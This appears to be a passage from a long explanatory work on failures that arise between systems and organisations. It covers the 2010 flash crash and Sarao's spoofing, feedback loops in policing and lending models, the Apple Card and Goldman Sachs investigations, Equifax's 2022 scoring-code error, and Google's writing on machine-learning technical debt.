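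Kirilenko and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* changed its account of the fast traders between versions. A 2014 draft concluded that they did not cause the crash but contributed to it. When few contracts remained on offer at a given price, the fast traders took the last ones and moved the price before slower traders could react. The 2017 journal version emphasizes a narrower finding, that the fast traders kept the same pattern of buying and selling as prices fell, while slower market makers, who also stand ready to buy and sell, changed theirs. Neither group could have absorbed the fund's sale. The fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts.

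The two versions are compatible, because a trading habit that does little harm on a calm day can deepen a fall when buyers are scarce. An investigator who looked for unusual behavior would clear the fast traders, even if their usual behavior had made the fall worse. The journal version draws no causal conclusions from its main statistical test, because traders' holdings and prices affect each other.

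Investors can buy the S&P 500 through E-mini futures or through SPY, a fund that trades on stock exchanges. When E-minis are cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, which lets a seller of futures draw on buyers in the stock market. In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found that this activity broke down before the crash, leaving the fund that was selling E-minis to rely on buyers in the futures market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes the selling fund as a victim. At the worst point, E-minis were on offer at more than 1 percent below what buyers would pay for SPY, and Yueshen estimates that the crash cost the selling fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

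Menkveld and Yueshen, who had access to the fund's trades, also found that half its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. This contradicts Nanex's argument that the fund never submitted orders that could trade immediately. Their evidence about the cause is weaker, and they call it "suggestive". Arbitrageurs may have stopped trading because prices were already behaving strangely, in which case the breakdown in arbitrage was partly an effect of the crisis.

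### The trader the investigation missed

In April 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling pressure, but the orders almost never traded.

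On May 6 the program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting offers to sell. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In a settlement with the CFTC, he also admitted contributing to the order imbalance that regulators had linked to the crash. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his help in identifying other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

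An admission in a settlement doesn't show how much the spoofing mattered. Sarao cancelled these orders at 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall began at about 2:42, though they could still have had an effect if they had already driven buyers away. The CFTC also found that he successfully manipulated E-mini prices on at least 12 days, only one of which had a flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) used millisecond data from the whole order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell. It considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash and supported the regulators' original explanation, as WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* also reported. Spoofing may well have contributed, but the evidence that it was the main cause is poor.

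The original investigators had missed the spoofing. Kirilenko, by then a former chief economist of the CFTC, said in a Bloomberg interview carried by Gulf Times that the futures analysis relied primarily on completed trades, which leave out cancelled orders. James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the report, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that the agency had the entire order book but was not looking for spoofing. The two accounts are compatible, since the agency could have held the data without using it. Robert Pease, a former CFTC lawyer who advised on the report, told International Business Times that few monitoring tools could detect spoofing in 2010. In the same article, Kirilenko still doubted that Sarao had played much of a role in the crash.

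### What each party could see

No trading firm's records could have settled these disputes, and neither could the records of a single exchange.

| Party | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| The selling fund | Its own orders and trades | Whether buyers kept the contracts or resold them |
| A fast-trading firm | Its own trades and the public order book | That one seller had 75,000 contracts to sell |
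| CME | Every E-mini order, including cancelled ones | Who was trading on the stock exchanges |
| A stock exchange | Orders on its own market | Orders elsewhere, including E-mini orders |
| Outside researchers | Public prices and quantities | Who placed each order |

The fund's records, for example, might show that heavy volume preceded its heavy selling, but they could not show whether that volume came from new buyers or from resales of the fund's own contracts. A fast trader could see its own reselling but not how the fund's program reacted.

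Regulators could combine more of the evidence, but they could not freely share it. Mathematical Investor's *Lessons from the “Flash Crash” regulatory fiasco* (2015) explains that US law bars the CFTC from disclosing who placed each order. David Easley and colleagues had found signs of abnormal trading in the hours before the crash, but without those identities they could not trace it to anyone. Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential account data, and they warned that other researchers would probably never be able to check their results. The CFTC later shut off academic access to the data.

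Less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a partial solution, a rule requiring a consolidated audit trail. It adopted the rule in 2012. Exchanges and brokers must report each order for US shares and listed options, including every change, transfer, cancellation and trade, with a code that identifies the customer. Investigators can follow one trader across many exchanges without first collecting incompatible records from each.

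The industry began reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2020, ten years after the crash. The system has since caused disputes over privacy and cost. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, and that July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the cost. The trail also excludes futures, so it would not have contained the fund's E-mini orders or Sarao's. Investigators of a similar crash would still have to match its records with the CFTC's.

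Researchers with official access have shown that this kind of matching can work. *When Prices Dislocate* (Menkveld, 2025) describes a study of sudden price jumps in European share-index futures. Working under a European Systemic Risk Board program, Menkveld and two co-authors combined the public order book with confidential records of who traded.

### The urn model

Slower feedback loops produce no sudden change for investigators to see on a chart, and each round can look like ordinary new evidence. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studied a police department that sends patrols where its records predict crime, then adds the crimes those patrols discover to the records.

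They represented the records as balls in an urn, red for neighborhood A and black for neighborhood B. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends a patrol to the matching neighborhood. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that color.

Suppose the neighborhoods have equal crime, every patrol finds some, and the urn starts with one ball of each color. If the first patrol goes to A, the urn holds two red balls and one black. A's chance of a visit the next day rises to two-thirds, although the department has learned nothing about B. After eight days the urn holds ten balls, and every split from one red and nine black to nine red and one black is equally likely. In four of those nine splits, one neighborhood has at least 80 percent of the balls. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the proportions less, so an early imbalance that arose by chance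 tends to last.

Unequal crime rates make the problem worse. Suppose patrols discover a crime on 20 percent of visits to A and 10 percent of visits to B. With equal numbers of visits, discoveries in A outnumber those in B by two to one, which matches the ratio of the crime rates. Once A holds two-thirds of the balls, it also gets twice as many visits, so the ratio of discoveries rises to four to one. When A holds four-fifths of the balls, the ratio is eight to one. Ensign and colleagues proved that A eventually receives almost every patrol, even if its crime rate is only slightly higher. Crimes that residents report weaken this effect but do not remove it.

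The proposed correction is to discard some discoveries. The department keeps each one with a probability equal to the other neighborhood's share of the balls. If A holds four-fifths of the balls, 1,000 days lead to about 800 visits to A and 160 discoveries there, of which the department keeps a fifth, or 32. The 200 visits to B lead to 20 discoveries, of which it keeps four-fifths, or 16. The ratio of kept discoveries is back to two to one. The correction requires the department to know how likely each visit was, and it fails if one neighborhood has no chance of a visit.

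### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a more general theory in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. D(θ) is the pattern of data that results when the owner uses a model with settings θ. The owner collects data from D(θ), fits a new model to it, uses that model and repeats. The process reaches a stable point when retraining gives back the same model.

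In the theory, ε limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the settings, β limits how quickly the slope of the error function changes as the data or the settings change, and γ is the error function's minimum curvature. If ε < γ/β, retraining always settles at a single stable point, because each round multiplies the model's distance from that point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If the data react more strongly than this condition allows, the model may never settle.

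Suppose a lender forecasts the default rate for a group of borrowers and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. The higher payments cause some additional defaults, so the actual rate is 6 percent plus half the forecast. A forecast of 6 percent produces a default rate of 9 percent. The lender retrains and forecasts 9, which produces 10.5, then 11.25, and the forecasts approach 12. With ordinary squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1, and here it is 0.5. If the actual rate were 6 percent plus 1.2 times the forecast, the forecasts would follow the same arithmetic as the runaway selling program, going from 6 to 13.2 to about 21.8 and climbing until something else stopped them.

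A forecast of 12 percent is accurate in this example only because the lender charges interest as if 12 percent of borrowers will default. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error once the world has reacted to it. An investigator who found that the forecasts matched the outcomes could easily miss the feedback loop.

### A lender that sees only its approvals

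The lender in that example at least sees how everyone in the group repays, unlike the bank that declined the woman with the missing credit limit. Loans correspond to the patrols in the urn model, and repayment records correspond to the discoveries.

Suppose 7 percent of applicants with a blank limit would default, and the bank lends to any group with an expected default rate below 10 percent. It makes ten trial loans to such applicants, and two default. At least two defaults would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. The bank now estimates a default rate of 20 percent and stops lending to the group. No new records arrive, so each retraining gives 20 percent again. The model is now stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, with an estimate nearly three times the true rate.

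The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the bank expects 3 percent of a group to default and the true rate is 15 percent, it lends, loses money and revises its estimate. A lender can learn from its own data that it was too generous, but not that it was too strict. This loop is also harsher than the urn, because a group that misses the cut-off gets no loans, while a neighborhood with few balls still gets an occasional visit.

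A hidden feedback loop can spread one bank's mistake to other banks. An applicant whom the first bank wrongly refuses may apply to three more, and the credit bureau records each application. Another bank's model may treat several recent applications as a sign of financial trouble and refuse the applicant partly for that reason. The bureau's file doesn't show that the first bank's error led to those applications.

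### Finding a loop and breaking it

Asking which component failed works poorly when the failure comes from a feedback loop. In the invented example where the selling program ran away, the multiplier was 1.08. The fund could have halved it by selling 4.5 percent of volume instead of 9, and fast traders could have halved it by reselling less, so that each sale added six contracts of volume instead of twelve. Either change would have stopped the runaway growth, so the fund's selling rate and the traders' reselling both pass the counterfactual test, yet neither component broke its own specification. Testing either component alone on recorded market data would not reveal the problem, because recorded data doesn't react to the component's output.

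It is more useful to ask who could interrupt the loop, and what else that would disrupt. On May 6 the exchange interrupted it by pausing trading for five seconds, which affected everyone and did not depend on a correct diagnosis. In June 2010 the SEC approved similar pauses for individual shares, more than three months before its staff published their explanation of the crash.

A lender can detect its own feedback loop by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it approves 2,000 applicants above its cut-off, of whom 60 default. It also approves a random 50 of the 1,000 applicants below the cut-off, of whom four default. Pooling the loans gives a default rate of 3.1 percent. But each of the 50 represents 20 applicants, so their four defaults count as 80. That brings the estimate for all 3,000 applicants to 140 defaults, or 4.7 percent. More usefully, the lender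 learns that about 8 percent of the people it refuses would default. If it accepts default rates of up to 10 percent, it may be refusing too many people.

Four defaults in fifty loans are consistent with a true default rate anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent. A larger sample would narrow that range but cost more in bad loans. The bank also has to record each applicant's chance of approval when it makes the decision, because it may not be able to reconstruct that chance after changing the model. If the chance was zero, no later weighting can recover the missing outcome.

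Such a trial shows the bank what it can't learn when it refuses applicants. To find a hidden feedback loop, someone has to vary one system's output at random and check whether another system's behavior changes in response. The credit bureau could help two banks do this by linking their records, but two competing investment firms would have to tell each other when they were changing their trades, which neither has much reason to do.

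## Consumer credit across company boundaries: Apple Card and the Equifax scoring error

Companies that provide consumer credit together usually have a contract, unlike investment firms caught in a hidden feedback loop, which may never have heard of each other. But one company's decision can still go wrong because of something inside another. This happened with Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs, and again in 2022, when the credit bureau Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks.

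### One card, two companies

Apple and Goldman signed their agreement in December 2017 and launched the card on August 20, 2019. Apple designed the phone interface, including the tool for disputing charges. Goldman set the credit policy, decided who got a card and with what limit, lent the money and investigated disputes. Advertisements nevertheless described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank."

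That November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that he had received 20 times his wife's credit limit. They filed joint tax returns, and she had the higher credit score. A customer service agent could not explain the difference in limits. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit, although the couple had no separate accounts. "Hard to get to a human for a correction though," he added, in a tweet quoted by PaymentsJournal. Within days, Goldman reviewed both women's files again and raised their limits to match their husbands'. The reviews settled the two complaints but did not establish why the limits had differed.

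### New York's investigation

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, published its findings in the *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The department reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, and interviewed applicants who had complained. It also analyzed Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the time from the launch to the first complaints.

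The department looked for both disparate treatment (deliberately using sex or another protected characteristic in a lending decision) and disparate impact (applying a neutral rule that produces unequal outcomes). It found no policy of giving women lower limits. To check for disparate impact, its examiners used regression analysis, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Goldman also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors that a lender may legally use, such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments.

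Many of these people believed that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms. But spouses who share a bank account still have separate credit records. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

The department was more critical of how Goldman dealt with surprised customers. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they approve someone for a low limit. Approved customers also had to wait six months to appeal. The department concluded that Goldman, under pressure to launch by a set date, seemed unprepared for its model to produce surprising results. Goldman could explain individual decisions when a regulator asked, so the problem was mostly that customers could not get the same explanations. Goldman dropped the six-month wait soon after the complaints, and the card's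 website now describes the data behind its credit terms.

### Equal treatment and unequal limits

The department's finding and the complaints could both be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a bank gives a $10,000 limit to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else. Of 1,000 men who apply, 600 have such a mortgage, but only 400 of 1,000 women do. The men's average limit is $7,600 and the women's is $6,400. A regression that holds mortgages constant would show no gap, because the bank gives men and women with the same mortgage status the same limit.

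The department reasoned that lenders may offer different terms for "objective differences" in creditworthiness, so the legal question was whether similar applicants got similar terms. Critics of credit scoring object that the records themselves are unequal. The department's report cites several of these critics, including Lisa Rice and Deidre Swesnik, who argued in 2013 that people with limited access to mainstream lenders have fewer chances to build good credit. For example, payday lenders typically don't report loans that customers repay, but unpaid loans often appear on credit reports.

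The department accepted much of this criticism. It wrote that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality and that anti-discrimination laws need strengthening. It also said that its finding about Apple Card did not show that access to credit was equal.

The published analysis is hard for outsiders to check. The report omits the characteristics the examiners held constant, the size of any remaining difference and its margin of error. US lenders generally may not ask card applicants their sex, so someone presumably had to infer it, perhaps from first names, and the report doesn't explain how. Hansson and his wife lived in a community property state, and New York isn't one, so their applications were presumably not in the data.

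Comparing men's and women's repayment would have tested the critics' objection more directly. Suppose that among applicants without a mortgage in their own name, 6 percent of men default but only 4 percent of women, perhaps because many of the women help pay a mortgage in a husband's name. A rule that treats these men and women alike would underestimate the women's creditworthiness. The regression is good evidence that Goldman applied the same standard to men and women, but it cannot show whether that standard predicted repayment equally well for both.

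### The disputes that never reached Goldman

A second investigation concerned cardholders who wanted to contest a charge. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described the failure in two settlements, *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2024) and *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024). Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

To dispute a charge, a customer selected it in Apple's Wallet app, tapped "Report an Issue" and filled in a short form. The phone then opened Apple's Messages app with a prepared message, and pressing "send" connected the customer to Goldman. On June 25, 2020, Apple added a second form for certain kinds of dispute. After sending the message, the customer received a link to this form with the words "Ok. We'll need a little more information about this transaction." If the customer did not complete it, Apple did not pass the dispute to Goldman.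 This happened with tens of thousands of disputes, and neither company investigated them or contacted the customers about them again.

The companies had told cardholders in their paperwork that they could report billing errors through Messages, so the first message could count as a formal notice under federal law. The lender must acknowledge such a notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Apple's software, however, treated the dispute as unfinished.

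If a customer contests a $300 charge but overlooks the link, Apple has a record of an abandoned form. Goldman has no dispute on file, only an unpaid $300 charge, and may report the debt to a credit bureau as overdue. Both records look ordinary, and the customer reasonably thinks the bank is investigating. To find the problem, someone had to compare the number of first messages with the number of cases Goldman opened. If customers sent 1,000 first messages in a day and Goldman opened 940 cases, the other 60 needed explaining. Knight Capital lacked a similar comparison of the orders entering and leaving its router.

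Goldman had more warning of trouble before the launch than the CFPB found Apple had. Presentations to Goldman's board mentioned "tight timelines" and the bank's first large-scale outsourcing of a customer contact center. On August 16, 2019, the board heard about an outside assessment of the card that found "no significant impediments to launch" but also found that the disputes system was "not fully ready" for technical reasons. Goldman launched the card four days later, more than five months after the target date. The contract let Apple seek $25 million for every 90 days of delay that Goldman caused.

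This warning is more relevant to the disputes that reached Goldman than to the lost ones, because Apple did not add the second form until ten months after the launch. According to the CFPB, between August 2019 and at least December 2021, Goldman was late in sending, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgments and 145,000 resolution letters. It also held customers liable for tens of thousands of charges they said they had not authorized, without first investigating properly.

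Repairing only Apple's form would therefore not have guaranteed a proper investigation for the customer with the $300 charge, and neither would repairing only Goldman's system, because the dispute never reached it. An investigator who tested one repair at a time could wrongly conclude that neither company was at fault.

Another failure between the two firms involved interest-free installments for Apple devices. Until at least July 2020, Apple's website did not offer the installment option to customers using browsers other than Apple's Safari. Apple controlled the checkout, and Goldman charged the interest. Thousands of customers complained that they had expected to pay no interest. In this case, Goldman could examine Apple's component, because the contract required the bank to review the checkout process for legal compliance. Goldman monitored the process, but customers were still misled.

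### Whether the orders still stand

The CFPB fined Apple $25 million and Goldman $45 million, and ordered Goldman to pay customers at least $19.8 million. It ended Apple's order on September 22, 2025, and waived any alleged failure to comply (CFPB, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* described this as one of a string of early closures before expected staff cuts, so the order's early end is poor evidence that Apple had fixed the problem. As of July 2026, the CFPB's case page, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, recorded no termination of Goldman's order.

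Apple's order had required it to test any major change to how it handled these disputes. Goldman's order contains a similar requirement, but it does not bind any company that takes over from Goldman, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Orders Apple, Goldman Sachs to Pay $90 Million* noted that Goldman is leaving the partnership. Replacing a card's bank is itself risky. Huspen (2026), in *CFPB issues response to Bilt's transition troubles*, reported that the CFPB was in discussions with Bilt, which gives rewards for paying rent, about a difficult changeover after Wells Fargo ended their card contract early.

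### A fixed date in Equifax's code

When Goldman reported a disputed debt as overdue, the error passed to a credit bureau and from there to other lenders. The scoring error began at Equifax, which is itself a credit bureau.

On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, which calculated credit scores. The CFPB described the resulting error in *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025). Some scoring models use attributes, or facts calculated from a person's file, that depend on the date, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The new code calculated these attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring formulas, such as FICO's, worked correctly, but Equifax applied them to incorrect attribute values, so some of the scores were wrong.

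Equifax also sold some of the incorrect attributes directly to lenders, who used them in their own scores. Equifax later sent those lenders corrected data. Any system using the data without Equifax's knowledge (an "undeclared consumer") would have received no correction.

The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system, but did not explain how the code got there, what the fixed date was or how anyone noticed the problem. According to MyChesCo's *Equifax Settles with Pennsylvania Over Reporting Error*, Equifax partly corrected the problem on April 6 and finished on April 8. This is probably why published accounts disagree about the end date.

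The Washington Times (2022) reported that the error occurred on an old server that Equifax planned to replace with a cloud system. The company has since emphasized its investment of more than $1.5 billion in new technology. Newer servers would not by themselves stop someone from releasing test code, though they may be easier to maintain.

Estimates of the damage vary because they count different things.

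| Source | People affected | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax (2022) | Fewer than 300,000 | Scores that moved by 25 points or more |
| CFPB | More than 600,000 | Scores that fell by 10 points or more |
| CFPB | 139,000 | Scores that fell by 25 points or more |
| National Mortgage News | About 76,000 | New Yorkers whose scores fell, by Equifax's estimate |

The two 25-point figures are compatible, since Equifax's statement did not separate score increases from decreases. Money's *Credit Score Snafu* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some scores had risen or fallen by more than 20 points. People whose scores rose had no reason to complain, and a lender that approved one of them by mistake might not find out until the borrower missed payments, if ever.

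### One applicant

In an invented case, a man applies for a car loan on March 28, 2022. He applied for five credit cards between January and March 2021 and has not applied for credit since. Each application left an inquiry in his Equifax file. The scoring model counts inquiries from the past six months, so the correct count is zero and his score should be 668.

Suppose the faulty code calculates everyone's attributes as if the date were April 1, 2021. The previous six months then start in October 2020 and include all five inquiries. His score is 641. The lender requires 660, so it refuses the loan.

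The score of 641 looks normal to the lender because it is within the usual range and no field is blank. A second score from another credit bureau might have been 670, but bureaus hold different records and often disagree by that much. A lender that also bought the applicant's full report could have read the dates and counted the recent inquiries itself, but lenders buy scores largely to avoid that work.

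Monitoring average scores would not have helped much either. If the lender receives 2,000 applications a week and the error lowers 5 percent of the scores by 25 points, the average falls by 1.25 points. If individual scores typically vary by about 80 points around the average, chance alone would move the weekly average by about 1.8 points.

Equifax had the files and both versions of the code, so it could have run a much more sensitive test by scoring the same people with both versions on the same day. Any difference would have come from the change. If the error affected 5 percent of people, a random sample of 100 files would miss it less than 1 percent of the time, assuming the fixed date was far enough in the past to affect scores. If the fixed date was the day of the test, the two versions would agree at first and differ later, so Equifax would have needed to repeat the comparison after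 the release. Equifax did eventually analyze how far scores had shifted, and the CFPB's figures come from that analysis.

### Why the stated reason hid the fault

The lender must send the man a letter explaining why it refused him. US lenders call these explanations adverse-action reasons. They commonly choose them by comparing the points an applicant received for each attribute with the maximum available, then listing the largest shortfalls. If zero inquiries earn 40 points and the man's five earn 13, he has lost 27 points. If that is his largest shortfall, his letter will cite "too many recent inquiries."

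This describes the model correctly and passes the counterfactual test, since a count of zero would have given him a score of 668 and the loan. But the method can only explain how the model turned its inputs into a score. It takes the count of five as given, and the root cause was the fixed date that produced that count. The woman in the earlier loan example could have received a similarly accurate letter saying she used too much of her available credit, although the real problem was a missing limit.

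The stated reason also suggests remedies that cannot work. He could stop applying for credit for six months, but he has already gone a year without applying. He could check his credit report, but it would list the five inquiries with their correct dates. According to Equifax, the error did not affect credit reports, so the document people are usually told to check contained no sign of it. If he disputed the inquiries, Equifax could truthfully answer that they were genuine.

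If the letter had specified "five inquiries between October 1, 2020 and April 1, 2021," both the man and the lender could have seen at once that the dates were wrong. To write that, the lender would have needed Equifax to send the date range along with the score.

Goldman's answers to New York's financial regulator had the same limit. Goldman could cite a woman's credit score and debts to show that it had followed its policy, but not that the credit bureau had calculated the score correctly. The regulator was investigating whether Goldman had discriminated, so it had little reason to examine the bureau's calculations.

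### How lenders and borrowers found out

Equifax began telling lenders about the error in May 2022, according to Newser's *Credit Scores for Millions Were Wrong* (2022), at least three weeks after fixing it. It made a public statement on August 2, after the Wall Street Journal's report. Much of the immediate harm fell on people who paid higher interest or went without a loan and had no way to recognize the cause, whereas Knight Capital had lost its own money and knew within minutes that something was wrong.

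Two days after its public statement, Equifax advised anyone who thought the error had affected them to contact their lender. This was reasonable advice by then because Equifax had been sending lenders corrected scores. Identifying the harmed borrowers required both the corrected scores, which Equifax had, and each lender's decision rules, which Equifax did not know. Equifax's own data were therefore not enough to support its early claim that "only a small number" of people may have received a different decision.

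Compensation depended on the same cooperation. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' prices, and that dozens did so. If a lender ignored the offer, its customers went uncompensated, and price corrections did little for people who never got a loan.

Three regulators have since settled with Equifax, so no court has tested their account at trial. Pennsylvania Attorney General (2024) asserted that the company broke the federal law requiring reasonable procedures to make credit reports as accurate as possible. NewtownPANow (2024) reported that Equifax paid the state $485,000 and that the error may have raised costs for an estimated 51,000 residents. New York obtained $725,000 in January 2025. The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million the same month, but that penalty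 also covered years of mishandled disputes about credit files, so its size does not show how serious the scoring error was. As of June 2026, the CFPB's case page, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, listed no termination. Equifax admitted no wrongdoing in the New York settlement and neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

New York's settlement required Equifax to improve its control of code changes and provide more training, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). Equifax must also check its customers' incident reports at least once a week, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. Equifax could notice a problem if twenty lenders reported odd scores in the same week, but a lender that saw only a few would probably blame chance and might not report them.

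## Google's machine-learning pipelines: technical debt and a record of outages

In 2022, the code that prepared inputs for Equifax's scoring formulas caused wrong scores, although the formulas themselves worked correctly. Engineers at Google had been warning about such surrounding code for years. In *Machine Learning*, a short workshop paper, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) argued that companies can build a machine-learning system quickly but may then face very large maintenance costs. They expanded the argument a year later in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", which also describes hidden feedback loops.

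The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992. A team that skips tests to meet a deadline saves time now but loses time later, because each further change takes longer. Sculley and colleagues accept that taking on such debt is sometimes sensible, but they worry more about debt that nobody has noticed. In machine learning, much of this unnoticed debt arises from the way data passes between systems, so an engineer could read every line of one component and still miss it.

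This kind of debt also makes failures harder to diagnose, because counterfactual tests are difficult to run on components that adjust to one another.

### Changing anything changes everything

Machine-learning models mix their inputs together, so changing one input can alter how the model uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything."

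Suppose a lender's model estimates income from the applicant's own statement and from a payroll company's records. The two sources have independent errors with equal variance, so the model gives each half the weight. The payroll company then changes its software, and the variance of its errors triples. After the next retraining, the model gives the applicant's statement three-quarters of the weight. People who exaggerate their income now get larger loans. An investigator would probably suspect the lender's checks on applicants' statements, but those checks haven't changed.

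Engineers sometimes try to limit entanglement by training several models separately and combining their answers, but improving one model can still make the combined answers worse. Suppose three models vote on ten cases. The first is wrong on three of them and the others on two each, with no overlap, so the majority is always right. A new version of the first model is wrong on only two cases, but they are the same two that the second model gets wrong, so the majority is now wrong on both.

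### When a better model makes worse decisions

A correction cascade starts when a team needs a model for a problem slightly different from one an existing model solves. The quickest solution is to train a small second model that adjusts the first one's output. Other teams may then add their own corrections on top.

At a hypothetical bank, the risk team estimates each borrower's chance of default, and its estimates are four percentage points too high. The car-loan team feeds them into a second model, which has learned to subtract four points. The team lends when the corrected estimate is below 10 percent. It has 1,000 applicants whose true chance of default is 8 percent and 1,000 whose true chance is 12 percent. The risk team then fixes its model.

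| Risk model | With the car-loan team's correction | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Old: estimates 12 and 16 percent | 8 and 12 percent: lends to the safer group only | 12 and 16 percent: lends to nobody |
| Improved: estimates 8 and 12 percent | 4 and 8 percent: lends to both groups | 8 and 12 percent: lends to the safer group only |

The improved risk model is exactly right, but the bank now lends to 1,000 people it should have refused, of whom about 120 will default. The risk team's tests show an improvement, and the car-loan team has changed nothing. Either undoing the improvement or removing the correction would repair the bank's decisions, so both conditions pass the counterfactual test. But if the car-loan team had removed its correction before the risk team's fix, the bank would have stopped making car loans. Sculley and colleagues call this situation an "improvement deadlock".

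The timing can also mislead investigators. If the risk team removes one point of error each month, the riskier group's corrected estimate falls from 12 percent to 11 and then 10, and the bank still refuses to lend to them. In the third month it reaches 9 percent, and all 1,000 get loans. An investigator looking for what changed that month would find an update just like the previous two.

The car-loan team could have rescored past borrowers with the improved model and retrained its correction before the switch, but only if the risk team had told it in advance. Sculley and colleagues suggest avoiding the correction model, either by adding inputs to the first model that distinguish the two kinds of case or by doing the extra work of building a separate model.

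### Inputs and outputs that nobody tracks

The risk team's estimates are an example of an unstable data dependency, an input whose behavior can change over time, often because another team controls it. The usual protection is to keep using a frozen copy of the input until someone has tested the new version, though the copy gradually goes out of date.

The risk team could warn the car-loan team about a change, but it can't warn an undeclared consumer. Suppose the bank's debt collectors read the risk estimates from a log file and phone everyone whose estimate is above 50. When the risk team switches from percentages to fractions, 60 becomes 0.6 and the calls stop. The collectors' software hasn't changed, and the risk team doesn't know they use its file. Sculley and colleagues recommend access controls, which make other teams ask before using an output.

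Some inputs contribute almost nothing to a model but can still break it. In an example from the 2015 paper, a company replaces its product numbers and leaves both the old and new numbers in a model to ease the change. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, reasonably thinking it is obsolete, and the model fails because it still relies on those numbers for some products.

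Sculley and colleagues advise teams to find such inputs by leaving out one at a time and measuring the effect. This usually means retraining the model without the input, which lets it learn to rely on something else. A model already in use has not been retrained when an input disappears, so losing an input that seemed unnecessary in the test can still cause a failure.

### The code around the model

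Code for learning and prediction may make up 5 percent or less of a mature system. Much of the rest can be glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. For example, a fraud-detection package might accept only American dates, so a bank uses a short script to convert its records. When the bank opens a branch in London, the script reads 3 April as March 4. The package still works as documented, so testing it would not reveal the error. Glue code that prepares data can grow into what Sculley and colleagues call a "pipeline jungle", a tangle of steps and intermediate files that engineers can test only by running the entire pipeline.

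Configuration, the settings that determine which data and options a model uses, can have more lines than the code. The 2015 paper lists typical complications: one feature has wrong values from September 14 to 17, another has no data before October 7, and the code for a third has to change after November 1. An investigator who retrained the model without knowing about these exceptions could introduce a new fault while looking for the old one.

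Even with the right settings, retraining may not reproduce the same model. Many training methods use random numbers, and machines working in parallel may finish in a different order each time. If an investigator changes one setting, retrains once and gets a different result, the cause may be the setting or chance. Training each version several times would help to tell which, but this is expensive for large models.

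### Ninety-six outages

Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not tally failures. The 2015 paper cites Knight Capital's loss to illustrate the danger of old experimental code, but Power Peg, the code involved, was a retired trading function, not an experiment.

In *How ML Breaks*, Google engineers Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of the company's largest and oldest continuously running machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. They classified the outages by whether the cause involved machine learning and by whether it involved distributed computing, in which many machines share the work. Most outages did not center on machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline's distributed design.

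The published figures come from secondhand summaries and do not quite match. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports 96 outages, 60 of them with causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5 percent. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by McGlohon, another Google engineer, classifies 30 percent of postmortems as "inherent to ML" and 40 percent as "inherent to distributed systems". The gap may be about seven outages that involved machine learning without being specific to it, but neither summary explains the difference.

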